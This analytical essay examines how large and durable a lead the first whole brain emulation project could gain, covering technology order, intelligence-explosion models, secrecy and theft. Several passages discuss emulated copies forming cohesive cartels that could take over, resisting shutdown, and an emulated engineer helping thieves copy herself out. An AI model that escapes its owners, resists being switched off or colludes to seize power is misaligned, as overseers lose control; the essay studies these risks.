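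The size of the lead then depends on who owns the scan. If a public consortium puts it online, every group with a working cell model can start on the same day, and the scan gives nobody a lead. If a company keeps it private, a rival that has not begun scanning must complete its own scan to catch up. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, adds that a few brains might then serve as the templates for many emulations, because no others would be available for a while.

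### If cell modelling arrives last

One group could build the first emulation unexpectedly if the scans and computers were already in place but nobody knew quite why the models failed. Sandberg points out that the breakthrough could come after a long period without visible progress, when most people had stopped paying attention.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) studied the same situation for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. By a singularity they mean the point when machines as capable as people begin to improve machine intelligence quickly. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper until someone works out the software, and the winner can then run many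 copies at once. He expected strong first-mover advantages and a temptation to neglect safety in the software-limited case. He noted that the same surplus of hardware could build up before the first emulation if neuroscience were the obstacle.

The talk also suggests that money buys less of a lead here, so a rich project would have only a modest advantage over a small laboratory with a good idea. Researchers often have to finish one slow experiment before they can come up with the next idea, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

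A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains that emulation might arrive abruptly, even though most technology improves smoothly, because its builders copy a design instead of inventing one. If a more advanced civilisation kept its machines in a locked room nearby, years of progress in lock-picking would yield nothing until the door opened. Another reader gives the example of Nimbus, a cipher whose designer believed that breaking it would require trying all 2^128 keys. Within a year of its publication, somebody found a method that took about 2^10 steps.

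The Nimbus example also shows that such a lead may be worth little once the method is public, since anyone who reads how the attack works can repeat it. A project that solved cell modelling could be ahead for a decade if it kept the answer secret, or for a few weeks if it published. The length of the lead depends more on secrecy for cell modelling than for either of the other two technologies.

### Sandberg's simulation of the order

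Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each case is. His program generates 100,000 possible histories. In each, it randomly picks the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. Serious work on scanning and its interpretation begins within the following 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten, while the spread for the neuroscience is 30 years. Emulation arrives once the computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

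| Last technology | With newer computing data | With older computing data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% |

The two columns differ only in the historical record of computer prices Sandberg used, but the most likely answer changes between them. He calls the percentages highly model-dependent and says the inputs are largely his own guesses.

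His figure for scanning is probably too low. The model limits spending on computing but not on scanning, which he lists as something to improve. Even the lowest current estimate for a human scan, about $4 billion, is several times his largest computing budget.

The simulation also does not fit well with the earlier talk, in which Shulman and Sandberg argued that an early breakthrough would be gradual and a late one sudden. In the simulation, emulation tends to arrive earlier in the histories where neuroscience or scanning is the last technology to be ready. This is partly because Sandberg assumed that serious scanning would start within 30 years, while in some histories computers take very long to become good enough. An early first emulation therefore doesn't guarantee that several groups will succeed at about the same time.

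### Leads in earlier races

States have raced each other to develop several technologies, and the dates they succeeded are well known. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on nuclear history, gives the Soviet dates for the long-range missile and the first satellite.

| Achievement | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
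| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

These leads depend heavily on which milestone is chosen. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was only nine months if we count the simpler bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion. An American reached space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin, but he did not go into orbit. Claims about the first emulation would invite similar disputes, since a rival could produce something that talks sensibly long before it had one that learns.

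The table gives some support to Hanson's argument about retooling. The United States launched a satellite within four months of Sputnik because it already had suitable rockets. The Soviet Union began its all-out effort on the atomic bomb only after Hiroshima and had to build reactors and factories, so it took four years even with spies inside the American project. The satellite case resembles an emulation race in which the rivals already have their scans and computers, while the bomb case is closer to one in which the second project still has to build its microscopes.

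The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did, and in November 1957 the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. But by 1961 the United States had more intercontinental missiles.

One firm's lead over another is harder to measure, because companies choose what to announce. Remington-Rand sold its first large computer two years before IBM entered the market, and the two sides of the race to sequence the human genome published their drafts in the same month. Kokotajlo guesses that the leader in a heavily funded technology is usually about a year ahead of the next project. Hanson's figure is close to that, but neither gives supporting data.

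All these examples had a determined second competitor, which is why people remember them as races. They can't tell us how often nobody follows.

### The likely order as of 2026

Computing no longer looks like the last of the required technologies to be ready, at least for a short demonstration. According to Schons, simulating a neuron and its synapses usually takes 1 to 10 million operations per second. An emulation with 86 billion neurons would therefore need roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, which is at or below the bottom of the range that Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2008. Large AI companies already own enough processors for that. The conclusion would change if an emulation had to track the chemistry inside each cell.

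Cell modelling is technically furthest behind, mainly for lack of recordings. Schons thinks robust recordings of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if at all. Small insects could be within reach soon. The larval zebrafish is also promising, since researchers have recorded about 80% of its neurons and are mapping its wiring. In ZAPBench, a public contest, entrants now try to predict the activity of more than 70,000 of those neurons. Progress of this kind is open to everyone, so any lead in modelling should stay short as long as universities do most of the work.

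The order also depends on when sponsors choose to spend. They have little reason to pay for a human scan before the models work in mice. If they wait, the human scan will come last, even though modelling was the harder problem. Several sponsors would then start scanning at about the same time, with published models, and the lead would depend on how many microscopes each could buy. On the same estimate of 16,000 microscope-years, a sponsor with 8,000 microscopes would finish in two years and one with 4,000 in four, so the richer sponsor would lead by two years.

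Two developments could overturn this. A government or foundation might pay for a detailed human scan for medical reasons and publish it before anyone could model it. Only the software would then remain, and a small group could write it without warning. Or a company such as Flourish might work out the learning rules first and keep them secret. Rivals would notice if the company started ordering thousands of microscopes, but they could not learn the rules from those orders.

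If several sponsors still want a human emulation by then, which cheap AI makes less likely, a lead of one to three years seems the most reasonable guess. With two sponsors, the benchmark lead is the full ten years. With only one, there would be no second project and so no lead to measure. No other country has landed people on the Moon, for example, since the United States did so in 1969.

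## Whether emulated researchers would widen the lead

The estimate of a one-to-three-year lead assumes that humans do the research in every project. A project with a working emulation could use emulated copies of its engineers instead, and Shulman thought this would turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

### From scarce engineers to scarce processors

Shulman made his case in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post of 22 November 2008. A billion-dollar project might employ a few thousand scientists and engineers of mixed ability, and he assumed they would still be making good progress when their emulations became cheap enough to sell. The project could then run a copy of one of its best engineers for less than it would pay to hire another person. It could run her at high speed until she had learned a new field, then copy her as often as it liked. Skilled people would no longer be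 scarce, so the amount of research would depend on how much computing hardware the project could get.

A government could give its project much of the country's server capacity, which Shulman thought would be enough to run many millions of emulated researchers. If a few thousand people had been making progress, millions should be able to cut the computing power each emulation needs several-fold. The same hardware could then run several times as many researchers, who would reduce the requirement further. A private company, if no government seized it first, would have to earn the money for hardware or persuade someone to provide it. Shulman imagined the company secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, and proving its success by producing a long original text moments after they asked for one.

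Before the first sane emulation could start this loop, its running costs would have to fall 100- to 400-fold, to a senior professional's $200 an hour, without help from emulated staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI models become about 2.5 times more efficient every year. If emulations improved at that pace, the fall in costs would take five to six and a half years, though it could be faster because Hanson expected the first savings to come easily. Even so, a rival one to three years behind might have its own sane emulation before the leader's were worth employing. Shulman's argument therefore depends on the lead in reaching an emulation cheaper than a human engineer, and another project may get there first.

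The number of these engineers would also be limited at first. At $2 an hour per processor, an emulation that costs $200 an hour uses 100 processors, so a company with a million processors could run 10,000 emulations, several times its human staff. To run a million, it would need emulations another hundred times cheaper or a hundred times as much hardware.

### The feedback model

Shulman's model of the loop has three quantities:

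- *s*, the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulations.
- *h*, the amount of hardware the project has.
- *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project has *h* × *e* researchers, so its accumulated research grows at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*. Shulman held *h* fixed in the short run and made *e* depend on *s*, but did not say how. The simplest assumption is that *e* is proportional to *s* to the power *a*, so efficiency doubles *a* times whenever accumulated research doubles.

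If *a* is below 1, every doubling of knowledge takes longer than the last. If it is exactly 1, knowledge and efficiency both double at regular intervals. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

Suppose the leader enters this loop a year before its follower. They have equal hardware and learn nothing from each other, and knowledge at first grows fast enough to double in six months. The table shows how many times more researchers the leader can run on the same hardware.

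| Exponent *a* | 1 year after the leader's start | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.07 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 1.2 | 7 | 18 | about 350 |

If *a* is 1.2, the leader's efficiency becomes infinite after 3.6 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. People use these formulas because they might fit a large part of the growth before something stops it. Ord also lists the widening gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers of AI that improves itself.

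With equal hardware, the follower goes through the same stages exactly a year after the leader, whatever the exponent is. The exponent determines how much progress that one-year lead represents.

Shulman wrote that ten times more hardware than steady growth requires would cause an immediate explosion. Under the assumption used here, extra hardware only makes growth faster. Ten times as much would shorten a six-month doubling time to 18 days, which would feel like an explosion. But if *a* is below 1, the growth still slows down.

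### Evidence on the exponent

Nobody can measure *a* for emulations yet. Economists have estimated the same quantity for AI software, where they call it the returns to research effort. Tadepalli compares how fast AI models become more efficient at fixed tasks, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast research staff at the leading companies grows, about 2.4-fold a year. He gets an exponent of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

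At 0.83 a follower slowly catches up in relative terms, while at 1.89 the formula would take the leader to infinity in ten months, before the follower in the table had started.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the exponent. They calculate that if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the inputs are uncertain. The data come from years in which computing budgets also grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true exponent would be lower. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. The figures also rely on a rough measure of research labour, the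 number of people who published papers in a field.

I expect a lower exponent for emulations, at least after the first few years. AI researchers can replace one method with a completely different one, but an emulation's engineers have to keep the same brain working. Hanson expected the early savings because the first emulation would probably copy much more detail than it needed. This source of savings ends once the engineers have removed the unnecessary detail.

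Suppose the possible efficiency gains total a factor of 1,000, and *a* is 1.2 until they run out. The leader exhausts them after two and a half years, when it is about 44 times as efficient as the follower. The follower exhausts them a year later, and the two are then equally efficient. A lot could happen in that year, but the leader's advantage would not keep growing.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it works. He argued that people who could do that without driving it insane could also make it smarter. If he is right, the savings may have no such limit. But the leader would then be redesigning minds, and its later products would no longer strictly be emulations.

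### What the model leaves out

Shulman's *s* counts every researcher-year equally, although a huge team working briefly would probably achieve less than a small one working for years. Emulations reduce this problem, because a project can run a few of them very fast instead of many at once.

The model also leaves out experiments. To test a shortcut, the project must run the altered emulation long enough to see whether it stays sane, which takes processors away from the emulated researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study the same conflict in AI. Runaway growth looks possible if more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. Otherwise, it happens only if new ideas make further ideas so much easier to find that a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause it.

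Some of the experiments also require physical work. An emulation can do any desk job on her first day, but she can't stain tissue or record from a live mouse without a robot. In Tadepalli's model, if a tenth of the research tasks always stayed with the original human staff, even unlimited numbers of emulated colleagues could raise the project's output only about 370-fold. That figure uses his central assumption about how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If it can't make up for it at all, the limit is tenfold.

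Ord includes the time each round of improvement takes, which most models ignore. If that time is fixed, growth can still be very fast, but it never becomes infinite by a definite date, however large each improvement is. If every new version of an emulation needs a month of testing, a one-year lead amounts to twelve versions. Faster processors could shorten tests on the emulation itself, but not experiments on living synapses.

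Finally, a project's hardware would not stay fixed if it could sell its emulations' work and buy more processors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of reinvestment in a model of the whole economy. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, its simple simulation reaches runaway growth within six years. The simulation does not show whether one company would pull ahead, since all of them could reinvest.

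### Whether a follower could buy its way back

Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic mistake in economics. He argued that selling emulations at a profit would make a company richer, but anyone else with money could pay for research too. Shulman answered that only the leader would know how to make a cheap emulation, so it would get far more research for each dollar. Yudkowsky compared this to the leader getting researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else paid retail.

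Hanson replied that a company using its own emulations still bears an opportunity cost, which is the value of what it gives up by not using them elsewhere. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $40 an hour to run and could be rented out for $200. Each hour she spends on the company's own research costs it $200 in lost rent. Hanson added that if buying wholesale from yourself were such an advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to do it. In fact, conglomerates usually work better when broken up.

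Who is right depends on what limits the leader's sales. If it can't get more processors, Hanson is right, because every hour of research replaces an hour it could have sold for $200. But suppose it can rent as many processors as it wants and is the only seller. To sell more hours it has to lower its price, so it stops expanding when one more hour would add only $40 to its revenue. An extra hour of research then costs the leader $40, while a rival would have to pay $200 for the same work, if the leader agreed to sell to it at all.

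The leader can have a wholesale advantage, but only while its monopoly lasts. It could prolong the monopoly by selling services and keeping its code private.

Miller objected instead that a follower can raise all the money it wants if investors expect it to be profitable in the long run, so higher earnings give the leader no financial advantage. In the model, hardware may matter more than who started first when the exponent *a* is near 1. With *a* at 1 and a fourfold gap in efficiency, a follower that used the money to buy twice the leader's hardware would catch up in a year, and one with four times the hardware would need only four months. But if the leader kept twice as much hardware as the follower, the gap would widen fourfold every year.

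Shulman replied that lenders must be able to trust courts to enforce the contract and governments not to seize the company. He thought that if a loan paid for runaway growth, the borrower might become too powerful for anyone to make it repay. This mostly discourages lending to the company closest to such growth, which would usually be the leader. A follower's investors have the more ordinary worry that the leader may have taken the customers before the follower has anything to sell.

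By then both companies might have a cheaper source of researchers anyway. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI was completing 26% of its research and development work by August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. They estimate that if AI matched human experts at today's running costs, one large developer's computers could do the work of at least two million researchers. Another 10,000 emulated engineers would seem a small addition. If AI companies rent such AI systems to anyone who pays, the leader and the follower get the same help at the same price, so the leader gains little from employing its own emulations.

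### A workforce of copies

Shulman also thought that emulated staff would be unusually united. In a comment under Hanson's post *Emulations Go Foom*, he imagined a project that scans skilled people who share an ideology. There would then be millions of experts who started out with exactly the same aims, instead of thousands for hire, and he thought this would make it easy to form cartels of unprecedented size and cohesion.

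Hanson doubted it, arguing that a project seeking profit would choose people who stay sane as emulations and can earn high wages, and that such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He asked, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Shulman replied that a chief executive could scan close friends or relatives and test their loyalty afterwards, and that emulations able to act as a cartel would bring in much higher profits.

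Shulman also thought Hanson's own scenario required very obedient emulations, because owners would switch off huge numbers of them whenever their training became obsolete. In his example, Google's servers hold millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. A new programming language makes her skills worthless, and Google plans to replace every Alice with a Bob. The Alices may revolt unless Google has enough control over them to switch them off without resistance. Shulman argued that somebody could use that same control to build a disciplined group that takes over.

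Hanson thought milder measures would be enough. Owners could fit hardware that disables an emulation who is due for eviction, promise her a retirement at slow speed, or make other copies of Alice her owners, so that they are the ones who switch her off. He did not think these measures would lead to a totalitarian world government. A research lead requires much less than either of them was discussing, since the Alices only have to work on the company's problem and keep the results secret.

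*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) developed the idea further, using "superorganism" for a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group could save an engineer's state when she is most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Deleting each copy before her values had time to change would keep the whole workforce loyal.

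Perhaps few people would agree to this, but Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought that you die.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned. Suppose a thousand copies of one engineer each spend a month on a different shortcut. Only one of them can be the template for next month's copies, and the others can leave only notes. Shulman's method lets the group save a new state after an engineer has learned something, but all the experience it keeps still has to fit into one mind. The method would suit routine work better than research, where much of what people know is hard to write down.

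Hanson also suspected that extreme loyalty would somewhat reduce mental agility. He thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply, since an emulation can agree to terms before she is created. He conceded that copies of the same highly trained worker would coordinate a bit better than other people.

That small advantage has a drawback, because the copies also share one person's blind spots. Yudkowsky worried that emulations might all slowly go insane in the same way, and a project staffed from a single template would be especially vulnerable to this. The leader's most dependable gain is that emulated engineers who exist only on the project's computers, loyal or not, can't resign and join a rival unless the law gives them the right to leave.

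## How quickly secrets would leak

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast useful knowledge reaches rivals. This report calls any such transfer a leak, whether it happens through theft or a conference talk. The people who built the first emulation would know most of what a rival needed, and they could resign, though emulated engineers might not be able to.

### Four things to hide

A project with a working emulation would have four kinds of secret:

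1. That emulating a human brain is possible at all.
2. Which route works, meaning which kind of scan and which kind of cell model are good enough.
3. The details of implementation, including thousands of settings, repairs and shortcuts.
4. The emulation itself, as a file that anyone with enough processors could run.

The fact that a project had succeeded would be the hardest secret to keep, because one boast would reveal it. A donor who had funded the project for fame would announce it at once. A company could try to hide it, as Shulman suggested, and would find this easier today than in 2008. Any chatbot can now write a long text on request, so the demonstration he planned for billionaires would convince nobody. A sudden supply of good books and games would also no longer make outsiders suspect an emulation, because they would assume that AI had made them.

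The technical route to an emulation would be hard to keep secret because it can be described in a few words. "Swell the tissue and label these twelve proteins" might save years for a rival that had been working with electron microscopes, and a single employee could remember it. Outsiders may also work out the route from what the project buys, and if the early research happened at universities, journals will already have published most of it.

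Implementation details are much harder to pass on, because no single person knows them all and few people write them down. Von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) describes how engineers in ordinary industries often need know-how so specialised that nobody has published it. They can develop it themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask another specialist, and the specialist most likely to know often works for a competitor. A rival could learn a good deal about emulation this way, but only piece by piece. Hanson expected most of the savings after the first success to come from many small improvements, so these details would do the most to protect a cost advantage.

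The emulation file contains all the details in working order, but no explanation of them. A rival that had the file would not need to know why the emulation worked in order to run it.

### The ways out

The most obvious way for secrets to leak is through staff. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and many of them already know each other. Shiu took his knowledge of the leading fly model from a university to Eon without breaking any confidence, since he had published it. Companies also share staff. Wired reported in June 2026 that a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spends a fifth of his time at the start-up Flourish. Alphabet's venture fund owns part of Flourish, so both employers presumably approve, but it would still be hard to keep what he learns at DeepMind separate from his work at Flourish.

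Suppliers also learn about a project from what it buys. A microscope maker knows how many instruments a customer has ordered, and a chip maker knows how many processors. A developer that rents computers reveals more, because the emulation runs on another company's machines. Miller's plan to make the first emulation cheaply on rented hardware therefore fits badly with Shulman's plan to keep it secret. The companies that rent out the most computers are also the AI companies that would have the most use for a working brain model.

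Hanson thought regulatory approval for emulated workers might take months or years. A regulator could hardly judge whether an emulation was safe to employ without testing it and asking how the company had made it. Even if the agency was discreet, more people would then know the method.

A company that sells the program itself gives the customer everything in it. Shulman suggested selling only what emulations produce or say, so that their data never travels to a vulnerable place. His examples included phone-sex lines, where an emulation could earn money abroad while its file stayed in the building.

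Even then, a rival could buy many of an emulation's answers and train an ordinary AI model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The copy would behave like the emulation in familiar situations without containing a model of anyone's brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations, even distilled ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work. If that is right, few rivals would bother to distill one.

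### How far Hanson and Shulman disagreed

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson argues mostly from history that emulation projects would leak. He thinks humans gained a vast lead over other animals because our innovations could hardly spread to them. The first farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because their neighbours could watch and learn. He expects emulation projects to be like industrial ones, with fierce competition and many leaks. He also thinks a project would start selling emulated labour even if this caused more leaks, because the revenue would be too large to resist.

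Shulman replied that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and gave Google and the investment firm Renaissance as examples. He added that armed forces have kept many secrets for much longer when the people involved supported the organisation's aim. Hanson answered that he had never claimed otherwise, only that human projects leak much more than humans leaked to chimpanzees.

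The comparison with chimpanzees does little to support Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead, because a company could leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees and still stay ahead for decades. Shulman's examples do not refute the estimate, because a secret that lasts a few months is consistent with a one-year lead. To choose between Hanson's and Shulman's views, one needs to know how long firms keep secrets from their competitors.

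### What rivals usually know

In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learn a firm's secrets. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

By this standard, rivals would know about a ten-year emulation project for more than eight of those years. But in Mansfield's earlier study of imitation, copying a product still took most of the time and money the innovator had spent. Together, the two studies suggest that rivals usually learn the method early but still have most of the work to do.

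Managers nevertheless think secrecy is worth the trouble. In 1994, the managers of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, 54% of those eligible, answered a questionnaire for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000). They estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each kind of protection had been effective. In most industries they put the least emphasis on patents and the most on secrecy and being early. Secrecy had become much more important for new products since a similar survey in the early 1980s.

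Secrecy was commonly the main protection for new manufacturing processes, for example in chemicals and semiconductors. An emulation whose owner sells only its work resembles a process, because customers see only the output. For computers and communications equipment, which customers can take apart, managers relied mainly on reaching the market early.

The survey is a limited guide to a single enormous invention. It counts innovations without weighting them by value, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a tenth of a firm's innovations might account for nine tenths of the value. It also does not measure how long secrets lasted. A manager could call secrecy effective because it delayed competitors by a year, which would be consistent with Mansfield's results. Many firms combine methods, such as keeping a product secret until it is on sale and then relying on a head start in marketing. Chemical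 firms sometimes patent one part of an invention and hide another. An emulation company could likewise patent its microscopes and hide its cell model.

Companies that sell AI should be a source of newer evidence on how quickly secrets leak. The number of months by which freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones is an imperfect measure of this, because a laboratory that catches up may have hired someone who knew the method or may have found it independently. Likewise, if a second emulation project succeeded a year after the first, outsiders might never learn whether it had copied anything.

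### What a one-year leak does to a lead

Kokotajlo's model of private discoveries shows how strongly leaks can affect a race. Suppose again that an emulation takes 100 discoveries, and that the leader makes 2.5 a year while its closest rival makes two. This time, each project learns the other's private discoveries after a fixed delay. The table shows how much sooner the leader would succeed than the rival.

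| Private discoveries leak after | Outsiders publish eight a year | Outsiders publish nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 months | 10 years |
| Five years | 10 weeks | 7 months |
| One year | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |

Even slow leaks remove most of the lead, because the two projects then share everything except their most recent work. The leader is ahead only by the extra discoveries it has made since the last leak.

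These numbers exaggerate the effect because they are based on the assumptions that no two projects make the same discovery and that a rival can use a leaked discovery at once. If putting it to use takes two more years, the effective delay rises from one year to three. The lead is then about six weeks with plenty of outside research and four months without any.

Steady progress is also the easiest case for a follower. If the leader instead completes the emulation with one large discovery that the rival would not have made for a long time, its lead lasts until the discovery leaks, which takes one to three years. This matches the guess for a race with several sponsors, which came from a different argument. The leader can get a much longer lead only if its main advantage is something that does not leak within a few years, such as many small adjustments.

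### The Manhattan Project

Shulman used the American atomic bomb project as evidence both that secrets leak and that they can be kept. He wrote that its secrets were hard to keep from the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported Communism, but that efforts to keep them from Nazi Germany were more successful. The German case is weaker evidence than it seems, since Germany's bomb programme stayed small and could not have made much use of the secrets.

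Different kinds of secrets about the atomic bomb got out in different ways. The destruction of Hiroshima showed the world that a bomb was possible. Within a week, the American government published an official history describing the main routes to one. By then, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed details of the plutonium bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. But the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

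An emulation project might have much less protection of this kind. It needs a scan and processors as a bomb project needs plutonium. If a consortium had put a scan online and processors could be rented, a rival would lack little except information.

The spies also show how much secrecy depends on the staff's convictions. Emulation attracts people with strong convictions. Some hope to live on as uploads, and others think that nobody should control the technology alone. A person who believed that a company was keeping a means of survival from the public might give away its methods without being paid. Shulman's solution was to choose loyal people to scan, but this helps only after the emulation works. Until then, the project needs thousands of human specialists, and the field is so small that the project cannot be very selective.

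### Stealing an emulation

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risks of emulation are closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They focus particularly on the theft of processor time. Emulation seems comparatively safe if computer owners can prevent such theft, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if it is easy.

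A stolen emulation is useless without a computer to run it on, and at first it would need an enormous one. If it occupied 20,000 processors with about 100 gigabytes of memory each, the file could be as large as two petabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about six months, and somebody would probably notice. An insider could copy it faster onto a hundred large hard drives, which would fit in the boot of a car. Anyone who bought the copy would then have to pay about $40,000 an hour to run the emulation at natural speed, and few criminals could hide a computer of that size.

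If the owner cuts the computing power the emulation needs by a factor of a thousand, and its memory shrinks in proportion, the file would be two terabytes and fit on one drive. A thief could copy it over the same connection in under five hours. The emulation would run on 20 processors, which the thief could steal or rent without attracting attention.

| | First emulation | After a thousandfold saving |
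|---|---|---|
| Largest likely file | 2 petabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | 6 months | Under 5 hours |
| Processors needed | 20,000 | 20 |
| Cost of an hour at natural speed | $40,000 | $40 |

The emulation therefore becomes easier to steal at the same time as it becomes more useful to a thief. Cheaper processors would similarly make it less expensive to run, though they would not shrink the file. This helps explain why Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors were still slow enough to make its effects gradual. Processors have become much faster since they wrote, so some of that safety has already been lost.

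Unlike a formula or a blueprint, an emulation might also help someone steal it. An emulated engineer who disliked her working conditions could see a thief as a rescuer. She might know the company's computers better than its guards did, and she would need to get only one copy of herself out. The company could cut her off from every network, but that would make her harder to employ, especially if it made its money by selling conversations with her.

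Theft would also end a lead more abruptly than any other leak. A follower that learns secrets from a former staff member still has months or years of work to do, while one that steals the emulation has the leader's product, minus any later improvements. The leader's best defence might be to improve the emulation quickly, so that a stolen copy is soon outdated.

### What escapes before anyone succeeds

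AI companies may gain more from these leaks than rivals in emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies would use the results long before anyone had finished a human emulation. Its author believes that AI more capable than people would probably wipe out humanity. He thinks a true human emulation could help prevent this by improving its own mind and then dealing with the danger, but he objects to the research that leads up to it.

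The argument has four steps:

1. A true emulation has to think, learn and stay recognisably human for years, so it must include nearly everything that matters in a brain.
2. Researchers will not get all of this at once. Some parts of the brain are much harder to reach, record or model than others, so there will be many years of partial brain emulations. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would be one.
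3. An AI company can use a part without having the whole. It can take one powerful element, such as a way of learning, and train an artificial network around it.
4. Partial results therefore make AI more capable without producing the human mind that was supposed to make it safer.

On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad, and most projects would stop within that range. The essay calls such research net harmful by default.

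The third step relies on the fact that an emulation has to work the way a particular human brain does, while an AI company's product only has to work. Like an AI company, an emulation project could use training to fill gaps in its knowledge, but each gap it fills this way makes the product less human. The essay imagines a program that matches a person for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes something else, because its method of learning did not come from a brain.

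Some companies already want the components of a brain emulation more than a complete one. A neuroscientist at Flourish, quoted in the essay, wants data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. According to the essay, another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and level of funding.

The case's main weakness is its lack of precedents. The author, who says he is not close to being an expert in neuroscience, has the impression that few ideas have passed from brain research to AI so far. He attributes this to neuroscience not yet being advanced enough to offer much, but it could also be that AI has little use for the brain. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Koene and Sandberg discussed the question and concluded that emulation research may not help AI very much. Copying a brain need not require a better understanding of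 how its algorithms work.

A reader of the essay supports this with an example from AI. Engineers can inspect every number inside a large language model, but this has brought them no closer to a theory of intelligence. Perfect data about a brain might be just as hard to interpret.

Another objection in the comments is that the AI companies hardly need help, because their models improve quickly without brain data. The author replies that people who want emulations to make AI safer must believe that a brain can do something important that AI cannot yet do. If they are right, an emulation project will put that ability into a computer before the emulation is finished, and AI companies will want it. Otherwise, the emulation would arrive too late to help.

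This is a good answer to people whose aim is safer AI, but a weaker one to a foundation that wants to cure brain diseases or a rich person who wants to be uploaded. Their plans don't require the brain to outperform AI at anything, so their results may contain nothing for an AI company to take.

### Whether anyone could seal the project

The essay calls it highly implausible that one large, well-funded organisation could contain potentially dangerous partial results until the emulation is complete, because the work is too complex and takes too many years. Even if nobody took a partial emulation out of the building, the tools for making one would spread. A method that can copy a whole brain can copy a small piece of cortex first, and people who change jobs take such methods with them. Outsiders also gain from knowing with confidence that something is possible.

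The author thinks two ways of making the project safer would also fail. Researchers could try to copy a brain without studying how its parts work, but in practice they would need to test models of single neurons and small circuits to find out whether their methods worked. Or they could reproduce only the fast electrical signals and leave out the slow changes by which a brain learns. The result might be accurate for a second or half a minute, but he thinks it would be about as useful as a language model, which companies already have.

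He is probably right about a project that stays sealed from beginning to end. The firms Mansfield studied generally could not hide a development decision for two years, and an emulation might take twenty. Thousands of microscopes would need buildings, technicians and deliveries. Shulman's example of military secrecy shows that governments can keep secrets better than firms, but the largest such project still lost its most important secrets to a foreign power within about three years.

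Keeping only the last stage secret would be much easier. If a scan were public and published models almost worked, a company of a hundred people could finish the emulation in secret in a year or two, and organizations often keep secrets for that long.

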